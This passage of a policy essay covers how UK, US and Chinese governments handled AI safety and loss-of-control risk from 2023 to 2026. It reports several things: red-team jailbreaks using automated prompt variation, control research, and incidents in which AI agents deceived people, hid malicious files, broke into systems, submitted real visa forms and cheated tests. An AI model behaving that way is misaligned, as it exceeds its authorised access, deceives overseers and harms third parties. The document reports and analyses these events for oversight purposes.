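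His first advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who had begun to warn about its dangers, and Paul Christiano, the safety researcher whose optimism about governments Muehlhauser had recorded a decade earlier. The head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, also joined, so security officials were involved from the start. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, led the work to prepare an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. At the summit, in November 2023, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute.

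### Staff and leaders

The AI Security Institute said in May 2024 that it had more than 30 researchers and would open an office in San Francisco to recruit from the companies there. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*. They came from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star found that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty". The director's advertised salary started at £100,000, so some researchers may earn more than the director.

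The scientific leaders had the clearest records of prior concern about safety. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had led a safety team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind that worked on alignment. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that coordination was important and under-resourced. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had run OpenAI's governance team and helped found an AI governance research centre at Oxford, according to The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*.

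Oliver Ilott, the institute's first director, was a civil servant from the prime minister's private office. Adam Beaumont, who replaced him as interim director in September 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. De Zoete took over in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported. He had been a political adviser in the education department and had founded a company that helped people cut their household bills. All three seem to have come to AI safety through government work. A state can apparently fill the technical posts with specialists who are worried about AI and still appoint the kind of managers it usually does, as the arguments about recruitment would predict.

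De Zoete nevertheless knows the institute's original purpose well, because he helped to write it. His chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The director shares power equally with a chief research officer, who leads the science while the director handles policy, operations and national security. This gives a scientist more say than Weinberg had at Oak Ridge.

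Irving, however, announced in 2026 that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a non-profit alignment organisation in California. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he called the institute his favourite job so far and said he would continue to advise it. He had expected to give up technical safety research when he joined the government because he thought most of it had to happen inside companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". He writes that company safety teams tend to work within a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that nobody knows whether those strategies will be enough.

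### From Safety to Security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Days earlier the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and the timing suggests that British ministers had the American government in mind. The institute stopped working on bias and freedom of speech, and set up a team on criminal misuse to run jointly with the Home Office.

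The institute continued to work on loss of control after it was renamed. In his letter to Parliament about the change, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that risks might come not only from malicious users "but from the models themselves". Two months after the renaming, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other machines. In *AI Security Institute*, a government answer from October 2025, Lloyd (2025) listed the institute's subjects as cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

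The AI Security Institute's *About* page from mid-2026 lists seven example research areas. Three of them (alignment, control and autonomy) concern whether a system does what its operators intend and whether they could stop it if it did not. "Control" means overseeing a model safely even if it is somewhat misaligned. According to Irving, no AI developer had such defences when the institute began studying them, so its researchers played games in which one team built a simulated defence and another attacked it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using monitors of this kind, though Irving doesn't claim the institute caused this.

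Funding for this research has also grown. The Alignment Project, a grant scheme the institute launched after the renaming, had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams by June 2026. Some of that money comes from outside partners, including AI companies, so the total is not a direct measure of what the state will spend. The institute's own budget of £66 million a year covers risks ranging from hacking to political persuasion, and the share that goes to loss of control is not clear from the total.

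The institute's grants, tests and list of research areas all indicate that its loss-of-control work grew in absolute terms, though not necessarily as a share of the total. The new name may even have protected that work, since "security" was easier to defend in 2025 than "safety". Still, Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read Beaumont's arrival from GCHQ as a step towards defence and away from safety. Transformer, in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, expected it to cement the focus on national security. They were probably right about the leadership's emphasis and language.

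### What the tests found

Much of the institute's testing is about misuse. Its "red team" tries to get models to give dangerous help. When a New York Times reporter visited in May 2026, the team was asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so the team used a program to send it thousands of varied prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

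In December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Testers could still get round the safety rules of every system they tested.

Another test, from the spring of 2026, measured how well models could attack a company's network. The attack had 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

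The findings from August 2026 bear more directly on control. In a report on 122 runs of AI agents, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, so at least 103 of the runs, or 84 per cent, had none. Nineteen is still a large number for behaviour nobody requested, particularly if a company runs thousands of agents at once.

That month Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* described a test of Mythos in which the model tried to install malicious software without anyone telling it to. It invented false identities to persuade people to approve its actions, researched its targets, and rewrote files so they looked harmless. The researchers stopped the test after about an hour. The institute said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly without explicit prompting.

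Researchers often remove restrictions that the public versions of models have before testing the models on hard problems. These results therefore show what a model may do if its restrictions fail, but not how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. A government building such a system itself would need this kind of evidence, and the institute can produce it in days or weeks.

### Access by agreement

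The institute can't require a company to hand over a model, and it can't block a release. It depends on voluntary agreements, which have been unreliable from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a parliamentary committee found some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to at Bletchley.

The institute's access to models improved as its reputation grew. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing. But in September Anthropic did not give it the next version, Mythos 5.1. Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, and a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold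 models from UK agency*. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

British ministers spent the next few weeks negotiating at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he warned that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

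Even when the institute has access to a model, it may know little about how the company made it. The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the leading models. The institute's website claims "privileged access to their development approaches". The accounts may differ because companies share some methods and withhold others, but either way the companies choose what to share. By contrast, an inspector from Naval Reactors could examine a plant's design before construction began.

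Legislation could change this. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by the autumn of 2026 the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, a minister replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). In his October speech, Narayan told companies that they should not release a system if they could not control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, pointed out in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

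Critics also worry that the institute is too close to the companies. Several of its leaders used to work for them, it keeps much of its research private, and it has a reason to stay on good terms with them because it needs their permission to test their models. Matt Clifford, one of the taskforce's original advisers, resigned as chairman of a government research agency in September 2026 after an MP questioned his new job at Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The following month, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie*, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a new government laboratory credits worth £200 million for using their models.

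The institute has published many embarrassing results, which is evidence against the charge that it protects the companies whose models it tests, though the public can't see what it leaves out. The opposite complaint, that it would slow innovation or repeat what companies already do, was common in 2023 but now looks the weaker of the two. The institute's testers found things that companies had missed, and nobody has shown that its tests delayed a useful product by much.

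### After Sunak

The institute has now outlasted two prime ministers. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept it after the July 2024 election. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, says the government gave it £240 million in 2025 and puts the equivalent American agency's budget at $10 million a year. Starmer also made Leung his adviser on AI. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI Adviser* (2025) says she would help Britain to "prepare for the impacts of transformative AI", though the announcement puts more weight on economic growth.

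Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in 2026, abolished the technology department and moved the institute into a new office that serves the prime minister and cabinet. This formally brought the institute closer to power, but the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, which announced the change in July, mentioned the institute in only one sentence. The rest was mostly about a new AI Taskforce for improving public services and making the country richer. In a September letter to de Zoete, the chairman of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

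Burnham's ministers became more vocal after the summer's incidents with runaway agents. In March Narayan had told Parliament that the possibility of losing control was "taken seriously by many experts", but did not quite say that he was one of them (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). By October he was saying that the public was right to expect the government to take it seriously. Later that month the government promised the institute another £120 million, nearly twice its current annual budget (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same package included £100 million for a laboratory to detect biological threats.

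After two changes of leader, the government still has an organisation concerned with AGI safety, with staff and money, and several of the same people still run it. The proposed law that would have constrained companies was dropped when it first reached government.

Britain also has little commercial reason to play down the risks of AI. Google DeepMind is the only major AI developer based there, and its parent company is American, so a warning from the institute rarely threatens a British lead. However, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI firms and hardware, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If one of those firms came close to the frontier, ministers would have to decide whether to let the institute delay it. Under the present rules, the firm could refuse to be tested.

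## The United States government and advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so an official in Washington who worried about losing control of AI could do far more than one in London. Between October 2023 and January 2025 the US government had several such officials. It has had few in senior posts since, although the evidence of danger has grown.

President Biden seems to have become concerned about AI while in office. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that fake pictures of the president and voice-cloning software had alarmed Biden, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which he watched at Camp David, added to his worries. In October 2023 he signed an order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). It defined the models that most needed watching as those that might make chemical, biological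 or nuclear weapons easier to build, carry out powerful cyber attacks, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and had an initial budget of about $10 million. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a lawyer who had advised Biden on economic policy. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, made Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety.

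Christiano came to the job with an unusually clear record of concern about AI risk. He had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training them on people's ratings of their answers. He then founded a non-profit to study alignment. A year before his appointment, he published his estimate that AI had a 22 per cent chance of taking over from humanity. VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees threatened to resign over his expected arrival because they thought his links to effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks seriously, would compromise the agency's objectivity.

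He had much less authority than his title suggested. The institute could test models that companies chose to share, but it could not stop a release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share theirs. That October Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* summarises as directing the government to lead safe AI development. Biden told the institute to check whether models could act maliciously on their own or build other dangerous models. The institute had no schedule to meet and could not change anyone else's, so it never had to choose between safety and meeting a deadline.

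Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Kelly left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In June, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators, although they had always been voluntary. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden back doors in foreign AI. He did not mention Christiano's position or loss of control in his announcement. That September, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, and found that agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find.

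Some work on control continued after the change. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for research on interpreting and controlling AI, partly because nobody fully understood how the models worked. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the White House science office under Michael Kratsios led the plan's development. Kratsios had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then worked for Scale AI, which supplies training data. In December 2025 CAISI staff described models cheating on their tests, for instance by finding the answers online. OpenAI's agents were trying to do roughly the same thing when they broke into Hugging Face.

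The choice of a new director showed that the White House had little interest in somebody like Christiano. According to press reports in spring 2026, the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, who had studied how weaker supervisors might control stronger models while at OpenAI and had then worked at Anthropic. The department replaced him within days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term.

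CAISI still tests models, but the public now sees less of the results. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Days after Trump signed an order on AI and security in June 2026, the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*. The order moved the most important judgements about powerful AI to an intelligence agency. Its officials may be better than CAISI's at handling secrets, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether they have understood a warning.

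### Two Manhattan Projects

The call for a national AGI project came from people who had shown little sign of worrying about control. The leaders of Congress appoint the 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The Commission's first recommendation in November 2024 was a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wanted multi-year contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. The recommendation did not mention safety, alignment or how to control such a system.

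Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was the plan's best-known advocate. He had worked on policy at Google and advised the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company. He argued that countries which are first to exploit a new technology can shift the balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. Calling for a race did not keep him out of government, as Trump then made him an under secretary of state, but one appointment proves little about how a president would staff an AGI project.

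Congress has not funded the commission's project. Its closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025. *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, quotes his order as asking for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, train models on them, and build agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The mission is a government AI programme by the definition used here, though it aims for better scientific tools rather than AGI.

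The department also relies heavily on the companies. After the first White House meeting on Genesis in December 2025, OpenAI pointed out that it had already put its models on supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Inside the White House meeting on its AI Genesis Mission* (2025). E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia among the companies that signed memorandums of understanding at the meeting.

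The energy secretary, Chris Wright, founded a fracking company. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, used to direct research at IBM. Neither seems to have warned publicly about losing control of AI before he took the job. Trump's order requires security for the platform, including rules on classified information, suppliers, cyber defence and who may use it. It does not require tests of whether the agents might evade their operators, although some agents may eventually run experiments in automated laboratories. The imagined laboratory on a military base involved much the same confusion of security with control.

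### The Pentagon's terms

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy for military AI. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their release, and created a board that could waive internal rules not required by law. He wrote that the department had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, and may have meant agreement between offices rather than the behaviour of AI. Either way, an officer who wanted to delay a system for more testing would find little support in the strategy.

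Hegseth also wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. It argued that existing models were too unreliable for such weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, handled the negotiations and publicly accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God-complex".

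On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of that week to agree. If it refused, he would cancel its contract and declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might sabotage. He also reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. He refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth applied the label.

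The government never invoked the Act. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, though an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related one. The case for Hegseth's position is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how soldiers use lawful weapons. But if an official can use the Act, as Hegseth threatened, to order a company to remove limits on what people do with a model, he could also try to remove limits on what the model does by itself, and the company's safety staff would have no say. That would be a form of soft nationalisation in which the person with the most power had publicly put speed first.

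In June Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), it tells defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while making sure their systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". Safety researchers use these words too, and this is one of the clearest references to control in Trump's orders, though it is less clear who is meant to control what. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, Trump says trust in the military depends on an unbroken chain of command. After the quarrel with Anthropic, "controllable" may partly mean that a supplier can't overrule a commander.

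Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) presents the memorandum as partly a response to that quarrel. The memorandum nevertheless included a waiver for Anthropic's Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using. It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. The article criticises the memorandum for leaving the most important answers in a classified annex.

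The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* is more favourable. It describes a government that no longer controls the core technology and cannot build better models than the companies do, so it tries to use their models quickly while creating ways to check them. If that is right, Trump asked for both speed and caution in his memorandum, whereas Hegseth treated them as opposites in his strategy and chose speed. Neither document names anyone who could stop a system on safety grounds against the wishes of the people deploying it.

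### Visible signals and official reactions

Muehlhauser's optimist expected leaders to take precautions once they saw signs of danger. The government had plenty of signs in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, more cases became public. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the Oxford-based research group GovAI, lists agents that left their test environments to break into other companies and one attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

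In another case, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode itself and disclosed it in October.

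OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, according to the Associated Press, it stopped training its latest models after agents had probed government websites, and Reuters reported that it shelved a planned release. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). These delays were voluntary and could be ended at any time, but they meet the practical test of letting evidence affect the timetable.

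The government mostly held meetings. On 4 August, officials and companies discussed how to review new models before launch. The talks followed what SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes as a number of incidents in which models seemed to go rogue. Taking part would be voluntary, and Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only the companies involved would see the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

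Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Trump was less worried. According to Axios, he said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This safeguard might not work, and it would depend entirely on one person's judgement and last only until the next election.

On 29 September technology executives signed a White House Accord that Trump called "morally binding" but the government could not enforce. It called for their companies to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have a board committee check their compliance. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump had rejected more regulation,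 saying it would hurt America in its competition with China, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

The Accord became more specific on 3 December, when its signatories met officials and agreed to hire auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a process for setting controls by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the controls would monitor alignment, to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they aimed to have their board committees meet by then.

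That wording describes the summer's failures quite well, and the White House probably would not have used it without having heard of the control problem. But each company will pick and pay its own auditor, as NASA's Shuttle programme used to pay for the safety staff who checked it. The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline and named no one outside the companies who could halt a training run.

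This response can be defended as proportionate, since the visa applications did no lasting harm and engineers found and closed the holes that OpenAI's agents had used. An official who saw only ordinary computer crime would reasonably ask for better security and faster reporting. But the agents also pursued their aims in ways nobody had requested, which is more worrying. So far, officials have paid attention to these signs but have not slowed anything down. Some of that attention may also have had electoral motives, since voters' fear of AI was an issue in November's midterm elections.

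Officials also depended on others for evidence. According to GovAI, the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the victims. California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules did not require an independent investigation. Incidents can make a leader concerned only if somebody reports them, and a company in a closer race might be slower to report them.

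### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates policy and does not build AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton spent most of his career as a lawyer for banks. He represented Goldman Sachs during the 2008 financial crisis and has no background in the technology industry, according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*. In Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and he was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He became intelligence director on 3 August 2026, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’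 for AI Policy* (2026). Two months later, Trump also gave him responsibility for AI. He seems to have said little in public about AI's dangers before that autumn.

One of his three vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. In 2024, as a commissioner, he objected when the agency acted against an AI writing tool, because he thought it wrong to punish a tool just for its possible use in fraud. In 2025 his agency began studying how companion chatbots affect children. These positions concern misuse and consumer harm. His agency could still be the most powerful part of the force, because it can demand documents and sue. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

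Michael, the official who fought Anthropic over Claude, was a senior executive at Uber before joining the Pentagon. Curi places him among those who worry that regulation would slow AI development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and campaigned against a Californian safety bill in 2024. Kupor told Curi that rigid laws could quickly become obsolete, and that "we need to win".

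None of the four is known to have warned about losing control of AI before his appointment. Some members outside the leadership had come across such warnings. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Asked whether America could pause if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent favoured some oversight behind the scenes, according to Curi, but he also called warnings of existential risk alarmist and unhelpful (The Straits Times, *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*).

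The task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. It asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Few official documents of Trump's second term had given control such prominence. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser and now co-chairs the science advisers, will lead the study. In 2025 he wrote that the "doomer narratives" about AI had been wrong, and accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. He might change his mind, and the study will draw on experts including Nobel laureates (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). If the study concluded that the danger was serious, his reputation as a sceptic would make that conclusion harder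 to dismiss.

The other work is more practical. Michael leads a committee on reporting incidents, Kupor one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson one on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, oversee the Accord. The day after the meeting, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. In November the Justice Department added its own task force on misuse, under Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

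The force's first case concerned the visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton also said that a company could not blame an agent for acting on its own. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

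That is sensible up to a point, because a company that must pay for its agents' damage has a reason to control them. But it treats loss of control as a product defect. Liability works when the victims survive to sue and the company can afford to pay, and it may do little about an accident so large that neither is true. In September Clayton had said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law could deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Kupor and other officials make a similar argument for the Accord. They told Curi that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, presumably because a company that misled investors about its controls could face lawsuits. People who had worked in finance were borrowing methods they knew, which mostly punish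 people after the harm has happened.

The force has 120 days to report to Trump. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the force's announcement, or on 12 February if it began when the force adopted its charter. Its subjects include AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. Under the charter, the force will also consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Officials expect industry to remain mainly responsible for managing the risks, and they can extend the force's work or move it to another agency, as Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reported.

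Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the AI task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, was more hopeful. He argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation could work, but that safety would also require involvement from government and others.

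### "The risk of not being first is high"

Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." He argued that falling behind would increase both identified and unidentified risks, especially those from America's adversaries, and that being first would make America better able to deal with those risks for its people. In an earlier CNBC interview he rejected a pause because other countries would keep developing the technology while America backed away. He compared AI with aviation, where he said the government had promoted flying and safety at the same time. He later named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors alongside China.

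Clayton's argument is strongest for misuse. A country with the best models can find its own software flaws before an enemy exploits them, and can probably learn about new weapons sooner. The argument may also hold for keeping control of AI if the leading country uses its lead to make its systems safe, as careful supporters of a national project recommend. Clayton did not say how long a lead he wanted or what evidence would justify using part of it for safety. Without those details, "being first" could justify hurrying at every stage.

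Aviation is also a less reassuring comparison than he suggested. The United States once had one agency both promote and regulate civil aviation. Congress removed the duty to promote it in 1996, after a fatal crash raised doubts about the agency's priorities. Congress had already split the Atomic Energy Commission for a similar reason.

Trump has claimed that America has "a very big lead" in AI. If he is right, the country could slow down somewhat without losing first place, but neither he nor Clayton has drawn that conclusion. Clayton's position has shifted in office, from saying in September that existing laws were enough to considering compulsory incident reports in October. He appears to be growing concerned about rogue agents, but as a matter of corporate responsibility, and he still wants candid talks with companies that avoid "holding people back".

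### The new Congress

The elections may matter more than the force's report. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by the podcast host Wiblin. Wiblin cites surveys in which 67 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

Congress now has detailed proposals to consider. On 30 November Amodei outlined a law under which the government could block models that failed independent tests, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes a full pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build such AI first. Either proposal would give somebody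 outside the companies legal power over their schedules, which the Accord does not.

Trump could veto both. Overriding him would take about 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 40 in the House, even if every Democrat voted to override. Wiblin thinks bipartisan measures have a better chance, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress and whistleblower protections. Congress could also attach AI rules to spending bills that the president needs. Wiblin is most confident about a law to stop China from stealing American models, which would protect the companies' secrets but not help them control their models.

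## China's state-directed AI effort

American officials who oppose slowing AI development usually cite China as the reason, assuming that its leaders would continue even if the US slowed down. Whether they would depends on what the Chinese state is trying to build and whether anyone with power over that effort worries about losing control of AI.

### Laboratories, companies and the armed forces

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Two state-backed laboratories do much of the public research. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory followed in 2020. Both train large models, but private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build the strongest ones.

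The state influences these companies through money, permits and personal attention. A national AI investment fund started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That month DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled American ones. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) recounts that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was soon meeting Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping. Companies also need official approval to offer a chatbot to the public. Chinese officials therefore have more ways to direct AI companies than American officials do, and could move to soft nationalisation quickly. But there is no public evidence that they already choose what the companies train.

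The closest thing to a declared AGI project is the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which Zhu Songchun founded in 2020 after a career in the United States. In 2023 Zhu urged the government to treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the national effort that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. The government is not known to have taken his advice. He thinks large language models are the wrong route to AGI, so his institute is not competing directly with OpenAI or DeepSeek.

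Chinese military doctrine calls for "intelligentised" warfare, and procurement notices show the armed forces buying AI for drones, intelligence analysis and help with command decisions. Buying these applications does not amount to an AGI programme, though a secret programme would not appear in public notices.

Analysts disagree about whether China is racing towards AGI. The American commission that called for a new Manhattan Project was sure that it was. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) also discusses such a race, but its editors end more cautiously, with a question that begins "If there is a nation-state AGI race". Singer and colleagues think the immediate priority of China's leadership has been economic growth, which mostly means getting existing AI into factories and offices.

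The public evidence fits Singer and colleagues' view better. But Liang has said DeepSeek's goal is AGI, and a government that wants AI for its factories will still support a company like his. China could therefore acquire an AGI programme by taking over a private one, much as Aschenbrenner expects the United States to do.

### What the leaders mean by safety

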